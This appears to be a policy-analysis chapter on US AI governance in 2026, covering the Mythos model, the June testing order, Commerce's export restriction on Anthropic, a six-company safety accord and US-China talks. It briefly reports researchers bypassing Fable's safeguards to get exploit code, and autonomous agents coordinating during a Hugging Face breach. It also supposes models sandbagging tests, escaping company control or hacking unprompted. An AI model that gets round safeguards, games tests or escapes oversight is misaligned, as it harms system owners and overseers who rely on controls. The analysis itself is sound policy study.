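The 2025 texts contained no rule for how officials should respond to a dangerous AI model, and officials needed one in April 2026. On April 7, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which it said could surpass human cybersecurity experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic let only selected customers use the model, according to CP24's *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (2026).

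### The first response to Mythos

The government and Anthropic were already in a dispute. The Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, had declared the company a "supply chain risk", and Trump had used social media to order all federal agencies to stop using its products. A federal judge blocked that order in March. But once Mythos existed, some agencies wanted it. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on April 17. Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) reported that the Treasury was among the interested agencies. Banks could use such a model to find their own weaknesses before hackers used one to break in.

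That month, Vance spoke on a call with the heads of the largest AI companies. In the Wall Street Journal article *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*, Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews (2026) describe him as alarmed that the new models threatened small-town banks, hospitals and water plants. "We all need to work together on this," he told them. His tone had changed greatly since his Paris speech 14 months earlier.

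Officials then asked Anthropic to delay giving Mythos to more organizations. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, compared the oversight he expected for advanced models to how the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. This alarmed allies who had supported the 2025 approach. David Sacks, one of the plan's three signatories, complained that people were treating Mythos "like some existential threat". He thought it wasn't one, as long as everyone used the new tools to strengthen their defenses.

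Sacks had less influence by then. He had left his White House post for the president's council of science advisers, and Sriram Krishnan planned to leave by the end of June, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, disagreed about the response to Mythos. Most of the people deciding what to do about the model had therefore not written the plan.

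### The testing order of June 2

Trump was due to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on May 21 but postponed it. He said he didn't want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead" over China, according to Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026). Some people familiar with the plans said the reason was that several chief executives could not attend the ceremony.

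Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the draft would have given the government up to 90 days to review a model, and the final version allowed 30. Trump's worry about China probably contributed to the cut. If so, this is one of the few cases where the race language can be linked to a specific change in a safety measure.

He signed the order on June 2 as Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

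1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how good at cyber operations a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The tests behind that decision are classified.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
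4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organizations such as power companies can fix their weaknesses early.

The 30-day testing period ends when the trusted partners get the model, although people often describe it as the 30 days before public release. If the partners received the model on October 1, the government could have it from September 1. The public launch might follow a day or a year after October 1, since the order sets no minimum interval.

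Every step is voluntary for the developer, and Trump wrote that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license or permit for releasing a model. The Action Plan lacked a threshold based on what a model can do rather than on a forecast, and this process has one. But the threshold covers only cyber abilities, and crossing it creates no duty for the company. A model that was good at deceiving its operators but mediocre at hacking would not cross the threshold.

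The 60 days ended on August 1. Three days later, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House to clear up confusion about the rules, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The administration finalized the framework that month but had not published it by September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

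A public list of hacking tests could help attackers and would let developers train their models to score well or badly on purpose, but secrecy prevents outside experts from finding mistakes in the tests. Dean Ball, the plan's main staff drafter, told Cognitive Revolution that he feared a future in which officials secretly decide what to do with models the public has never heard of. He compared society to a computer with many processors, of which a small group of busy officials, many with little background in AI, uses only a few.

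The order's language is familiar. Trump promised a cybersecurity effort that would enhance "our global AI dominance", a phrase from his January 2025 order. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), says the United States must remain "the global leader in AI innovation". The new order says "advanced AI capabilities" will "evolve", but not how far or how fast. It tells prosecutors to pursue people who use AI agents to break into computers, but doesn't say what to do about an agent that breaks in without being told to.

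### The export restriction of June 12

The administration signed an order that ruled out mandatory licensing under its new process, then ten days later used other means to impose a license requirement on one company.

- **June 9:** Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cybersecurity partners. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards.
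- **June 12:** Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could have access to either model. This included foreign employees of Anthropic in the United States.
- **June 26:** In a second letter, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5.
- **June 30:** Lutnick lifted the requirement for both models.
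- **July 1:** Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5.

The first letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationalities, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. According to Ball, the company had about 90 minutes' notice, but Anthropic later wrote that the order took effect immediately.

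The government did not publish the letter or explain its concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the concern to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models.

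Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. But its test is easy to understand and others could repeat it, and Commerce offered no public evidence against it. If the results are right, the restriction removed an ability that attackers could get elsewhere. Anthropic also says that CAISI, the government's own testing center, agreed that Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong. A defender of the decision could answer that officials had only days to judge a very powerful new model, and that a bypass that exposes minor flaws might later lead to a worse one. These reasons would justify a pause better than they justify a rule about nationality, since an American criminal could have used the same bypass.

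#### Did Commerce have the authority?

Lutnick relied on a 2018 export control law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also relied on a regulation meant to keep goods from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies several new steps in this reasoning:

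- Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. Biden's "diffusion" rule, which the Trump administration declined to enforce, covered model weights.
- Commerce treated using a model over the internet as an export. Three of its own published opinions, from 2009 to 2014, had taken the opposite view of cloud software when no technology or source code changes hands.
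- The regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter applied to every foreign person in the world.

Congress was considering a bill that would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought the department did not yet have it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter. The controls ended 18 days after they began. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick wrote that Commerce could reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The company had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity.

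Cooperation on future models was therefore no longer entirely voluntary for Anthropic, and the effect may have spread to its competitors. In the same weeks, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Sam Altman said publicly that the process wasn't "optimal", but OpenAI had a strong reason to agree, having just seen the government shut off a rival's best product.

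#### A conflict with the export strategy

In his July 2025 export order, Trump called for American AI to be "adopted worldwide" to secure the country's technological dominance. But for 18 days in June 2026, the Commerce Department required a license for every foreign user of two of the best American models.

The damage to an adoption strategy goes beyond lost sales, because a foreign hospital that builds its records system on an American model has to trust that the model will still work next month. Ball had spent part of the previous year assuring foreign officials that Washington would not turn off the models in a dispute. He told Cognitive Revolution that the restriction confirmed their biggest fear. Sobhan reported that some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI.

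The restriction would make more sense in a breakthrough race, where keeping a decisive system from rivals matters more than winning customers. But the government restored global access to Fable 5 within three weeks, so it probably did not think the model was decisive, and the reported concern was hacking. On the day Commerce lifted the controls, CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. That comparison is hard to reconcile with allowing one of them back on sale the next morning.

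### How much of the plan had the government carried out?

In June, while Fable was still unavailable, Ball told Cognitive Revolution that he thought the government had done 30% to 40% of the plan in 11 months, treating it as a to-do list. He called that "pretty good" and praised progress on connecting large electricity users to the grid and on military use of AI. Some of the work was classified, so outsiders could not fully check his estimate.

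The Wilson Center's public count from late August is roughly consistent with it. If each partly implemented recommendation counts as half, the total is 34 of 103, or 33%. The match depends on how partial items are counted, because counting only completed recommendations gives 7% and counting partly implemented ones as complete gives 59%.

Ball was more critical of senior officials. He said it would be hard to claim that the administration had followed the spirit of the plan, and his main example was the export restriction. In his view, senior officials first took the risks too lightly and then overreacted in ways that did not address them. He said civil servants and junior political staff had read the plan and were carrying it out well, but cabinet secretaries were reacting to events and did not ask what the plan recommended when Mythos appeared.

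Ball also thought politics influenced the treatment of Anthropic, along with real security concerns and a lack of expertise. He said the official explanation kept changing before settling on the access Anthropic had given SK Telecom, a South Korean company. Ball was not a neutral judge, since he had drafted the plan and was about to join OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main rivals, but neither role gave him an obvious reason to defend Anthropic.

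His account weakens one argument for putting AGI in the plan. If cabinet secretaries did not consult the plan in a crisis, a paragraph in it about much more powerful AI might not have helped them. A threshold in a signed order, with a named official responsible for acting on it, would have been harder to overlook. The June 2 order was supposed to provide something like this for cyber abilities, but Lutnick's letter came 50 days before the threshold was due.

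### "Whoever wins AI wins"

By August, AI systems themselves were also a source of danger. OpenAI was explaining how autonomous agents had coordinated during a breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. On September 12, Amodei said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed.

Trump answered the next day at a golf tournament in Ireland. ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes him as saying "we can put guardrails", but he said unnamed "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". He said he wanted to stay ahead of China "because whoever wins AI wins".

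Taken literally, Trump's sentence describes a winner-take-all race, which is closer to a breakthrough race than most of the Action Plan is. He did not say what the winner would gain, which the plan at least partly explained, or how anyone would know who had won. He was answering a reporter's question between golf shots, so the remark is weak evidence that he had adopted a theory about decisive AI. It is better evidence that he used the race as a reason not to slow down.

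In the other half of his answer, Trump ruled out some dangers altogether, calling them "things that won't happen." Vance did the same that month in his remark about Skynet, and Trump gave no reason for his prediction either.

### What does "super intelligence" mean now?

On September 22, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that US documents would use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" from now on. He said the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He called the new name a "much more accurate term" and said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" (Stan, *Trump tells the UN that AI is now 'super intelligence'*, 2026). He also rejected international control of AI as a "globalist scheme" (CNA, *Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight*, 2026).

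Officials have at least partly adopted the name. It appears in CAISI's new full name, and by November the export program's list of companies was called American SI Exports. But Congress wrote "artificial intelligence" into the statutory definition that Trump's own orders rely on, and a president cannot change a statute by renaming its subject.

"More accurate" could be a concession about AI's capability. A president who considered AI overhyped would hardly have chosen the name "super intelligence," and Trump used it five months after Mythos had begun to worry his officials. But the reason he gave was how the old name sounded, and the new name applies to all AI. Under the statutory definition, that includes a spam filter, so calling something "super intelligence" no longer implies that it can do anything better than a person.

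People can use the new name without conceding anything about when superintelligence will arrive, but it makes dates harder to discuss. Superintelligence usually means a threshold that AI has not yet crossed, so people can ask when it will arrive and what should happen first. If all AI is already super intelligence, it makes no sense to ask when it will arrive. Under the new meaning, ControlAI's 2025 request for a ban on superintelligence would apply to all AI, including spam filters.

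It isn't an admission of danger either, since Trump combined it with a promise to encourage the technology. Rules can avoid the confusion by describing the ability they cover, such as doing AI research without human help. But public debate depends on short words, and the government has taken one of the few that people used for AI far beyond human ability.

### The accord with six companies

By September 30, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after meeting Trump at the White House. It is a four-point document. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes its main contents:

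- Companies will adopt controls to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of their models. Alignment means how well a model's goals match what its developers intended.
- They will give oversight staff enough power to make sure that models do not hack or gain access to technical systems in ways nobody intended.
- Third parties will assess the companies, and an independent committee of each board will review reports on its controls.

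The accord goes further on loss of control than any of the 2025 texts. It treats a model's own behavior as something a company must watch, whether or not a criminal or a foreign government is involved. The Action Plan made no such request of companies.

It has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding", and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called it "a start". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race would reduce the harm. Even without penalties, the audits could be useful, because a bad result would give investors, customers and courts something to cite. That depends on whether the auditors are independent and whether companies publish the findings.

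Trump's own remarks at the event were about people misusing AI. He said he believed people would use frontier models for good, "and when they're not, I believe we are going to nab them", and he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Those agencies can arrest a hacker, but they can do much less about the problem the signed text addresses, which is a model slipping out of a company's control.

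### The talks with China

After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). If an AI agent escaped from an American company and began breaking into Chinese servers, Beijing might mistake this for an attack by the US government. American officials could use the channel to explain what had happened and share what they knew about stopping the agent. This would not require the two governments to trust each other much or agree about when AGI will arrive.

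The 2025 texts had proposed nothing similar. But Trump still did not favor cooperation in general. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported his refusal on October 2, days after the summit.

The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterward that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that neither government had put this in a written statement after the talks.

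Even if that last point were put in writing, it would cover only part of the problem. An officer could approve every missile launch while a company lost control of a model it was using for research. The Chinese phrase is broader, but a government can interpret it to mean state control of AI.

### What changed from the 2025 texts

| 2026 text or event | Form | Race language | Dates for AGI | Treatment of control |
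|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing order, June 2 | Order binding on agencies | "Global AI dominance" | None | Hacking by people |
| Export letter, June 12 | Binding on Anthropic, lifted June 30 | None reported | None reported | Access by foreign persons |
| Trump in Ireland, September 13 | Remark | "Whoever wins AI wins" | None | "Things that won't happen" |
| UN speech, September 22 | Remark, later used in official names | "Whoever wins super intelligence wins" | None | Rejects international control |
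| US–China dialogue, September | Announcement | Talks with the main rival | None reported | Channel for AI incidents |
| Six-company accord, by September 30 | Signed, not enforceable | None reported | None reported | Monitoring of models' alignment and behavior |
| Shenzhen talks, November | Remarks and separate accounts | "Joint guardrails" | None reported | Human control, without details |

The January 2025 order held up best, mainly because it was so vague. In June 2026, officials repeated its phrase "global AI dominance" while doing things its readers would not have expected. Officials could use the phrase to justify both shortening the review of new models from 90 days to 30 and keeping a model away from foreigners.

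Vance kept the position on regulation from his Paris speech, but his tone changed. In April he asked company leaders to work together against a danger from their own products, and in September he still rejected their requests for rules. The export order held up less well. Commerce acted against the order's central aim for 18 days, though the program went ahead.

The Action Plan's approach held better on some subjects than on others. Officials kept testing voluntary, but they made the NSA responsible for deciding which models cross the cyber threshold and kept the tests secret. None of the 2026 texts gives a date for AGI, even though the models were now capable enough to frighten cabinet members. The treatment of control did change, but mostly through the accord, which covers models that act on their own and has no penalties for companies that ignore it. The only measure that took a model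 away from its users concerned which people could log in.
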